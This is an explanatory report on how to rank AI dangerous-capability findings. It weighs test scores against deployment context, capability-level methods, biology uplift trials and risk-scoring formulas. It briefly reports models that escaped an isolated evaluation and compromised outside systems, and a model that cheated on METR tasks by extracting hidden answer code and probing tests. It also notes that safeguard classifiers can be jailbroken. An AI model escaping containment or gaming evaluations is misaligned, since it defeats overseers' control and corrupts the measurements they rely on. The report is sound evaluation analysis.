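# Ranking dangerous-capability findings for AI models across deployment settings

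## What is being ranked, and why does the setting change the answer?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, either by helping a person do something like break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon, or by taking harmful actions on its own. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run others. Deciding which results matter most is harder than sorting scores, because the same model can cause more or less harm depending on who can use it, what tools it has, and what safeguards or other barriers are in place.

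For example, Anthropic offers one Claude model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of the first pair, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes them as the same underlying model. The *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the next pair on 1 September, states more exactly that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The arrangement continues in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, where Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards for users it has vetted.

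For the September pair, Anthropic tested hacking skill on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. But when someone sends the same sort of request to Fable 5.1, a classifier (a separate model that screens traffic) flags it, and on most interfaces the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable's cyber performance was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 and published no cyber capability results for Fable.

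The same weights, with the same 98% score, therefore warrant very different levels of concern depending on the deployment setting. The lower level of concern is justified only to the extent that the classifiers work. Anthropic describes jailbreaking them (getting around them with crafted prompts) as extremely difficult but not impossible, and anyone who succeeded would reach the same model that wrote the 245 exploits.

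### What a finding consists of

The distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do goes back at least to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses "dangerous capability evaluations" for tests of ability and "alignment evaluations" for tests of whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its environment and keep copies of itself running).

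Many impressive skills are harmless. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes calling a skill a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. Producing fluent text about uranium enrichment doesn't meet that test for most people, because they have no centrifuges.

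A finding is one result of such an evaluation, stated with the model, the test and the test conditions. The number is easy to misread if any of these is missing. The Firefox finding is for Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. The test covered 50 categories of crash, with five attempts at each, and full marks required the model to read a secret and copy it to another directory. An earlier Claude model had already found the crashes, and Firefox 148 had already fixed the flaws. The model also worked against the browser's JavaScript engine without the process sandbox that normally contains an attack. Without these details, a reader could mistake the 98% for a success rate against people browsing the web.

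The term "the model" needs the same care because it can refer to different versions. In the biology and chemistry exercises, the experts Anthropic recruited generally worked with an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version with its safeguards removed, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Their results therefore don't directly show what a Fable customer can obtain.

### The vocabulary of risk

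*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. On ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 out of 16 markers of progress when left alone, and 12.61 when the harness (the software through which testers run the model) prompted it to continue each time it stopped early. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence than high ones, since a low score may reflect too little elicitation. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its intermediate steps could significantly improve its performance.

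A *threat model* specifies how an actor could use a capability to cause harm. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, uses the model to produce and deploy a known type of weapon. In CB-2, a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon uses the model in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, but it judges that the model falls short of CB-2. The same evidence about biology can therefore be alarming under one threat model but not the other.

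*Uplift* is how much more an actor achieves with the model than without it. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. Uplift in writing a protocol is a separate quantity from uplift in doing the laboratory work, so a finding about one is a poor substitute for a finding about the other.

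A *safeguard* is a measure that makes dangerous use of a model harder. Fable's cyber safeguard has two stages. First, a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything related to hacking. A trained classifier then examines the flagged traffic, and its output and the probe's together determine whether to block the conversation.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *Inherent risk* is the risk before accounting for safeguards, such as the danger Mythos 5.1 would pose if anybody could use it with the classifiers off. *Residual risk* is what remains after accounting for them. For CB-1, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights, and describes the remaining catastrophic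 risk as "low, but still not negligible". Even inherent risk depends on context, because estimating it requires assumptions about who the users are and the world they act in.

*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with other models and tools. Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5.1 gives no cyber uplift relative to Opus 4.8 is a claim about marginal risk, not about how much harm people can do with Opus 4.8.

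### The parts of a deployment context

The deployment context is everything about a model's use that the weights do not settle. It has five parts.

- The access route. A developer can keep a model for internal use, open it to vetted users, run it as a public service, or release open weights, which anyone can download and the developer can never take back. One model often has several routes. Besides Fable and vetted access to Mythos, Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to every Claude Enterprise customer, and Anthropic's own staff use the model in their daily work.
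- The users. CSIS pictures a ladder that each actor has already partly built out of money, expertise, materials and equipment. A model adds some of the missing rungs, so a novice and a state laboratory with the same model end up at different heights.
- Tools and autonomy. A model may only answer questions, or it may browse the web, run code and carry out long chains of actions. Shevlane and colleagues also count the number of users and running agents, and whether users can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own data.
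- The safeguards. These include what they let through as well as what they block. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search for vulnerabilities in source code and blocks the same search in compiled programs, where Anthropic considers it more often an attacker's technique.
- The surrounding defences. Software patches, browser sandboxes and the screening of DNA orders all lie outside the developer's product, and they still decide how far a capability gets.

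Each part can raise or lower the risk of a given finding, and contexts can change between releases even when their names stay the same. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from early testing, in which Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be right, since fewer blocks can mean fewer false alarms, but the number of blocks can't establish it. Blocked cyber requests to Fable 5.2 go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, so what a user can get out of Fable also depends partly on those two models.

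For these reasons, the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report for each major deployment configuration, rather than once per model, whether safeguards are adequate.

The actual setting can also differ from the planned one. An internal test in an isolated environment should be one of the most restricted settings, but in July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had found a way out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Anyone who had rated those models low-risk because only OpenAI could run them would have wrongly assumed that the isolation would hold.

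### Models, deployments and findings

People who talk about ranking AI risks may be ranking any of three things, and switching between them causes much confusion.

Some rankings order models by capability, much like an ordinary league table. This works best when testers remove the safeguards from every model and use the same harness, but the order still depends on the task. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced 245 full exploits, Mythos 5 produced 221 and Claude Opus 5 produced 131. Another of Anthropic's tests starts one step earlier, so the model has to find a flaw itself. There, Mythos 5 found something in 80.0% of trials, Opus 5 in 79.4% and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%. These gaps are tiny, and the order is different.

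Other rankings order deployments by risk. Each entry combines a model with a context, so Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have separate entries, although they would share one in any table of models.

Other rankings order findings by urgency, meaning how soon they need action and the consequences of waiting. A single deployment can have dozens of findings, some of which are already being addressed.

A hypothetical example shows how much the rankings can differ. Three models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, take the same hacking test, which produces one finding about each model.

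| Model | Test score | Who can use it today | What happens next | Capability | Deployment risk | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90% | Twelve staff on an isolated network | Customers get access in a month | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Birch | 60% | The general public, behind a leaky filter | A tested replacement filter goes live tonight | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Cedar | 40% | 500 business customers, with no filter | The weights go up for download on Friday | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

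Alder is the most capable model but, today, the least risky deployment. Birch is the riskiest deployment, but its developer has chosen the remedy and only has to switch it on. Cedar has the weakest score of the three but needs a decision first, because nobody can recall it after Friday. Individual places are debatable (500 unfiltered businesses may be worse than a leaky public service), but changing them in this way would not make the three columns agree.

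There is a reasonable argument for still paying most attention to the models, because safeguards fail and thieves may steal weights, but the capability remains. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. This seems right as a rule for how much protection a model needs, but it is too blunt for ranking deployments. It ranks Fable and Mythos equally, and it ignores the features of a deployment that, as Shevlane and colleagues themselves note, a developer can adjust in response to bad results.

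### Who needs the rankings

Developers need dangerous-capability findings to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards, but the findings don't determine the decision on their own. For example, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for cyber risk, though the company observed that the model was getting closer to the upper one. Anthropic still added further safeguards to the public version.

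Regulators mostly act on deployments. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the US government restricted access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026 over safety concerns about their capabilities. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. Access to Mythos 5 returned later, for a smaller group of users. A ranking of models could not have supported different decisions about the two, because it would list them as a single model.

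Outside testers have limited time, so they use a ranking to decide what to examine next and in which version of the model. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, asks developers for two versions. One is as close as possible to the deployed product, with its tools and safeguards in place, so that SecureBio can examine what customers will encounter. The other has no safety filters or safety training, so that it can examine what the model could still do if the safeguards failed. SecureBio then discloses which versions it had access to.

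Buyers must decide whether to let a model into their own systems and with what permissions. A hospital or ministry that connects a model to its internal network uses it in a setting the developer never tested, so the developer's ranking may not apply there. CSIS advises government agencies that buy frontier systems to require recurring evaluations, incident reports, audit logs, and a fresh assessment whenever the model's performance changes materially.

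## How does a test result become a capability level?

A raw test result is hard to rank on its own. Mythos 5.1's 245 exploits in 250 attempts can't be ranked against a score on an easier hacking test until somebody has worked out how hard each set of tasks was. A capability level is meant to solve this problem by summarising the difficulty of the dangerous tasks a model can do. Turning passes and failures into a level takes several decisions, and some of them can change which model ranks highest.

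### From success rates to a level

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a simple way to turn test results into a capability level. The company, which tests AI models for security risks, starts with tasks that have a clear score, known skill requirements and a defined difficulty level. Testers run each task several times under controlled conditions, because models often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They then take three steps.

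1. For each difficulty level, calculate the percentage of attempts that succeeded.
2. Plot those percentages against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone, and ends near zero.
3. Pick a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. That difficulty is the model's capability level.

Suppose two invented models, Hazel and Rowan, take a hacking test with six difficulty levels. Each level has ten tasks, and each model gets ten attempts at every task, so every percentage below comes from 100 attempts.

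| Difficulty level | Hazel | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 70% |
| 3 | 80% | 45% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the cut-off is 10% and straight lines join the points. Hazel's score falls from 30% at level 4 to 5% at level 5, reaching 10% four-fifths of the way along, so its capability level is 4.8. Rowan's score falls from 20% at level 5 to zero at level 6, reaching 10% halfway, so its capability level is 5.5 and it is the more capable model.

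With a cut-off of 50%, Hazel's level is 3.6 and Rowan's is 2.8, so Hazel now ranks as the more capable model. This is a rank reversal, in which a change of method changes the order even though the test results are the same. The two curves cross at level 4, where both models succeed 30% of the time, so Rowan ranks higher with any cut-off below 30% and Hazel with any cut-off above it.

The right cut-off depends on the threat model. Some attackers can retry with little effort and without being noticed, so a low success rate is enough for them. At level 5, ten independent attempts would give Rowan about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 40% for Hazel. Real attempts are rarely independent, though, since a model may make the same mistake every time. An attacker who gets only one attempt at a level 3 task before an alarm goes off would much prefer Hazel.

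Irregular accepts that a single number loses nuance but argues that decision-makers often need one anyway. That seems reasonable, but the lost nuance is a good reason to publish the whole curve next to the number.

The choice of cut-off also matters for real data. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts hacking tasks into four levels from novice to expert. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about 50% by the time of the report, which covers models released up to October 2025. AI therefore reached apprentice level more than a year earlier with a 10% cut-off than with a 50% cut-off.

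Testers can also measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. The model's level is then a length of time, often called a time horizon. AISI used a 50% cut-off for time horizons in the trends report and an 80% cut-off in its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

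This method only works if the hardest tasks are hard enough for models to fail. AISI's suite has just six tasks of eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, solved all six every time. If a model's success rate never falls to the cut-off, the test can only give a lower limit on its time horizon. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and without the cap it couldn't calculate the time horizons at all. But the cap also means that the published level understates what the model could do for someone willing to pay for more tokens.

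### What counts as a success

Someone also has to decide which attempts succeeded, and that decision can matter even more than the cut-off. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well AI models work on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, using a 50% time horizon as its measure. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

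METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating attempts as successes would put it far above Opus 4.6. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model, so it is not a neutral compromise. The missing data is also why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

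METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. A ranking that lists only "11.3 hours" would therefore give the number more weight than METR did.

METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for testing whether a model can do a long software job, because real jobs don't come with a hidden answer to copy. It makes less sense if the threat model is an AI system that gets around its restrictions. Digging out hidden source code is direct evidence of a skill relevant to that threat, and recording it as a failure loses that evidence. It would be better to report the cheating as a separate finding.

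### How much could be luck

Even if everyone agrees on the tasks and the scoring, results from a small number of runs depend a lot on chance. For example, AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to a full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. In results AISI published in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

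Ten runs per model are too few to show that Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 60% of them, is more capable than the model that succeeded in 30%. The exact 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 10 runs goes from about 26% to 88%. At a true success rate of 26%, ten runs would produce six or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and at a true rate of 88%, they would produce six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation for 3 successes in 10 gives an interval from about 7% to 65%, so both models could easily have a true success rate of 45%.

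Two intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference, so Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, is a more direct check. If the models were equally good and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. So the results don't establish which model is better at this task. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would need roughly 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be expensive, since a single run can use up to 100 million tokens.

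The same problem arises when comparing two versions of one model. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an earlier version completed 3 of 10 runs. The improvement from 3 to 6 is no better established than the gap with GPT-5.5. However, the newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete, and this is some further evidence of improvement. If the exact version is not given, a reader could find both 30% and 60% listed for "Mythos Preview" with no explanation.

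Counting completed steps gives more information about each run. The April version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Partial progress can reveal a difference between two models that both fail to finish, although a real attacker may gain little from an attack that stops halfway.

More runs would narrow the intervals, but only for this network. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI acknowledges that the results can't show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Similarly, Rowan's 20 successes at level 5 would be weaker evidence about level 5 tasks in general if they all came from two tasks that it solved every time than if they were spread across all ten.

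### When a model meets a threat model

A level describes one skill, but most serious attacks need several. Irregular therefore lists the combinations of capabilities that would be enough to carry out the attack in a threat model. Each combination is called a requirement set and has a minimum level for every capability in it. A model has to meet every minimum in at least one set.

For example, suppose the threat model is an AI agent that takes over a company's network without human help. An analyst might write down two requirement sets:

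- Software route: exploitation at level 4 and lateral movement (getting from one computer to others on the same network) at level 3.
- Phishing route: phishing at level 3 and lateral movement at level 3.

Now take two more invented models.

| Model | Phishing | Exploitation | Lateral movement | Average | Complete set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.3 | None |
| Willow | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.3 | Phishing route |

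Willow has the lower average score, but it is the only one that meets the threat model. Maple writes excellent phishing emails but cannot move beyond the first computer it reaches. The average doesn't show that a later version of Maple would complete the phishing route if it improved by one level in lateral movement, whereas no further improvement in phishing would be enough.

The rule depends on the analyst listing every attack route. If the analyst misses a third route that needs neither phishing nor exploitation, a model could pass the assessment and still be able to carry out the attack. Irregular recommends tailoring threat models to each organisation's concerns. This should make the list more relevant, but two organisations may then reach different verdicts from the same capability levels.

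The cut-off also affects how often a model completes a whole route. With a 10% cut-off, a model that has just reached both minimum levels on the phishing route would complete it only 1% of the time, assuming the two steps are independent and the model gets one attempt at each. With a 50% cut-off, the figure would be 25%. The success rate will be higher if the attacker can repeat each step, and lower if the model loses track of a long operation. Tests like The Last Ones are useful partly because they measure the whole chain directly.

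### Kinds of assessment and the strength of their evidence

Developers don't gather all this evidence for every model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

| Assessment | What testers do | What would show that the risk before safeguards is low enough | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model with earlier models, mostly on automated benchmarks | It is weaker than a model already judged safe without safeguards | Days |
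| Bottleneck | Test for a specific ability that experts think attackers lack | It leaves at least one essential bottleneck in place | A few days to a couple of weeks, sometimes longer |
| Threat simulation | Simulate a large part of an attack, often with and without the model | It fails in realistic conditions or adds little to people's success | Very resource-intensive, and may not be feasible for every model |

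A relative assessment gives the least direct evidence, because it borrows its conclusion from an earlier judgement about another model. If that judgement was wrong, the new one will be too. It works well for a model far below the frontier. For a model that beats all its predecessors, there is no safe model to compare it with, and the Forum warns that small benchmark gains become harder to interpret as a model approaches a level of concern. (A relative assessment can also support releasing a model that is about as capable as an earlier one, if the developer uses the same safeguards.)

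Bottleneck assessments reflect the threat more closely, and they fit Irregular's requirement sets, where one missing capability can block a whole route. But they depend on experts identifying the right bottleneck, and they usually test one model at a time, so they can miss an attacker who uses one model for ideas and another for practical details.

Threat simulations don't require anyone to guess the bottleneck, so a good one is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence. A negative result can still understate the danger if the simulation was too small or its participants were unskilled. A study can also overstate the danger if it gives participants a working laboratory and a clear goal, because this removes obstacles that a real attacker would face.

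The Forum suggests starting with the least demanding assessment and moving on to a more demanding one if the first can't rule out a problem. This saves effort, but a ranking should record which assessment the testers stopped at, because a finding of "no concern" is much weaker evidence after two days of benchmarks than after a large trial.

### Benchmarks and a laboratory trial

The difference between these kinds of evidence is especially clear in biology. According to a post by Luca Righetti for METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices without it on 7 of 8 benchmarks of computer-based work. Neither result measures performance in a laboratory, though both suggest that AI could make a large difference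 there.

Righetti and his co-authors tested this in the trial with 153 participants mentioned earlier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 77 novices to internet access plus AI models and 76 to internet access alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no written protocols or human guidance. The core sequence of tasks was cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

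Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

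Other measures were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the most useful number in the study, although it deserves less trust than a result from an analysis planned in advance.

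The gap between benchmarks and the laboratory has several plausible causes. Benchmark questions come from experts who know what to ask, whereas a beginner may not notice a wrong answer or know which detail to mention. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Beginners can also get less out of a model than it achieves alone, as novices using AI often did on the digital tasks.

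The trial is good evidence that high benchmark scores in mid-2025 did not translate into a large advantage for novices in the laboratory. METR reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But we can't infer from it how much the models of late 2026 would help. Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

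*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) gives a specific reason to think that newer models would do better. The researchers reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If bad advice was holding participants back, that obstacle is now smaller. But a beginner with good advice still has to carry it out by hand, and transcripts can't show how many more people would have finished with better advice. The size of the uplift from newer models will remain unknown until someone runs another trial.

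Trials will probably keep lagging behind the models. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR's post therefore suggests running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for the releases in between. Each trial would help show what the benchmark scores mean in practice. The proposal assumes that a developer can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial finds a dangerous capability, but that would be too late for a model released with open weights.

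## How do point-scoring schemes rank findings, and what do their numbers mean?

A capability level summarises what a model can do but leaves out most of the deployment context. Point-scoring schemes try to include both. An assessor gives points for several features, such as how freely a model acts and how easily someone would notice a problem, and a rule combines the points into one score. Findings are then ranked by score. The method is quick and its results look exact, but the order can depend as much on the numbers the designers picked as on the facts about the models.

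### Keeping the highest score

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage scheme from NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also releases AI models. In the first stage, assessors rate a model from 1 to 5 on three criteria. These are the main examples for each level.

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, recommendations, machine translation | Only answers requests |
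| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, speech or image synthesis | Deterministic agent |
| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| 5 | No examples | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no approval from the user |

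A model's overall score is the highest of its three scores for capabilities, autonomy and use. A hospital translation model that only answers requests gets 1 for capabilities, 1 for autonomy and 3 for use, so it scores 3 overall.

The score determines how much oversight the model receives. At a score of 1 or 2, engineers only have to document the evaluation results. At 3, they also document their risk mitigation measures and review everything periodically. A model that scores 4 or 5 needs a detailed risk assessment and approval, which comes from the head of a business unit for a 4 and from an independent committee for a 5.

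Every frontier model starts at 5, because NVIDIA defines such models partly by their ability to do a wide variety of undefined tasks. (NVIDIA wasn't developing any frontier models when it published the scheme in August 2025.) Ordinary safeguards don't lower the score, but it can fall from 5 to 4 if NVIDIA tests a model under well-defined conditions and then makes it technically impossible to use the model outside them.

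The example of Maple and Willow showed that an average can overstate a danger. An average can also hide one, because two low scores dilute a high one. NVIDIA's rule prevents this by keeping the highest score. To use the rule, assessors only have to agree that a 3 for use is about as serious as a 3 for capabilities. They don't have to decide how much worse a 4 is than a 3.

The disadvantage is that the rule produces many ties. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would both score 5, although they differ greatly in who can use them and for what. Claude Security, which runs on the same weights, might get a 4 if Anthropic could confine the model to scanning code and had tested it for that purpose. So the first stage can help a company decide how closely to examine a model, but it can barely rank frontier deployments.

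It can also underrate smaller models. A model with "no intended industry" gets the lowest score for use, although it could end up in a hospital or an army. This doesn't affect frontier models, which score 5 for capabilities anyway. But a basic text generator with no intended industry scores only 2 overall, regardless of who later downloads it.

### A formula that runs from 1 to 64

The second stage scores individual hazards, meaning specific ways the product could lead to harm. For frontier models, NVIDIA lists cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, persuasion and manipulation, and discrimination at scale. The formula is:

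**Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)**

NVIDIA calls the three terms likelihood, severity and observability. Assessors choose one value for each component.

| Component | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
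| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Scores can range from 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 to 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. A medium-probability hazard that is intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and random scores 3 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 18.

NVIDIA's template for recording these assessments uses disinformation as its example. It gives the hazard an initial score of 49, which the formula can't produce, and a residual score of 5 after three controls.

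Each bracket adds two values chosen from 0.5, 1 and 2, so it can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. A score of 64 needs a frequency of 4 and both brackets at 4. The smallest possible step down is to reduce one of those three numbers to 3:

- Lower frequency: 3 × 4 × 4 = 48
- Lower severity: 4 × 3 × 4 = 48
- Lower observability: 4 × 4 × 3 = 48

The next score below 64 is therefore 48, with nothing in between.

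The residual score of 5 is possible, but it requires a very effective control. The template's controls block toxic prompts to reduce likelihood, limit the rate of requests to slow the onset, and add a hidden watermark to make the output easier to detect. They don't change duration or predictability. From an initial score of 64, the lowest these controls could reach is 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 2) = 6.25. They could lower 48 to 5 only if the frequency dropped from 4 to 1, so blocking toxic prompts would have to turn a high probability into a very low one by itself.

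This could be a slip in a table meant to show the layout. It suggests that nobody checked the example against the formula, but it doesn't make the formula wrong.

A more serious problem is that the severity term omits the number of people harmed. Suppose one AI agent might permanently delete one customer's photographs, and another might help somebody cut off a city's electricity for a day. Both hazards have a low probability, happen instantly, are easy to detect and strike at random.

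| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer loses their photographs | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 20 |
| A city loses power for a day | 2 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 12.5 |

The photographs rank higher because their loss is permanent. Even if an assessor counted the blackout as permanent because some people would die in it, its score would rise only to 20, the same as the photographs. In NVIDIA's table, "localized" is a value for predictability, not a measure of how far a harm spreads.

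Frequency scores also understate large differences. A "high probability" hazard gets four times as many points as a "very low probability" one, though it could be thousands of times more likely. This limits how much credit a safeguard can receive, since even a filter that stopped 99.9% of attempts could reduce the frequency score by three-quarters at most.

Simkin and colleagues argue that because people perceive risk differently, the exact scores provide little insight, and comparing the relative levels of different models and risks is far more valuable. This is a sensible way to present the scores, but it makes their order the important part, and that order puts the photographs above the city.

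### Scoring flaws in AI agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) has a more elaborate formula. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, released version 0.8 in March 2026. AIVSS scores security flaws in AI agents, and a typical case is an agent that obeys instructions an attacker put in an email. It couldn't be applied directly to most of the findings in this report, because they concern dangerous capabilities. For example, the 245 exploits that Mythos 5.1 wrote aren't a flaw in Mythos that an attacker could use or a developer could patch.

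AIVSS starts with a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The CVSS base score depends on how an attacker would reach the system, how complex the attack is, and whether it needs special privileges or action by a user. It also depends on the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and of others connected to it. AIVSS requires version 4.0 of CVSS because the metrics in version 3.1 aren't directly comparable.

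OWASP adds to CVSS because the same flaw can do more damage in an agent. A passive reporting tool that an attacker can trick into running database commands is already dangerous, but an agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor.

Assessors therefore rate ten features of the agent:

- its autonomy
- the tools it controls
- how far natural language directs its actions
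- its use of information about its surroundings
- how much its behaviour varies
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- its memory
- its ability to take on different identities
- its interactions with other agents
- its ability to modify itself

Each feature gets 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. For tools, 0 means read-only tools or no outside access, 0.5 means some ability to write within tight limits, and 1 means broad tools with high authority. The ten ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10, which goes into two equations:

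**Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier**

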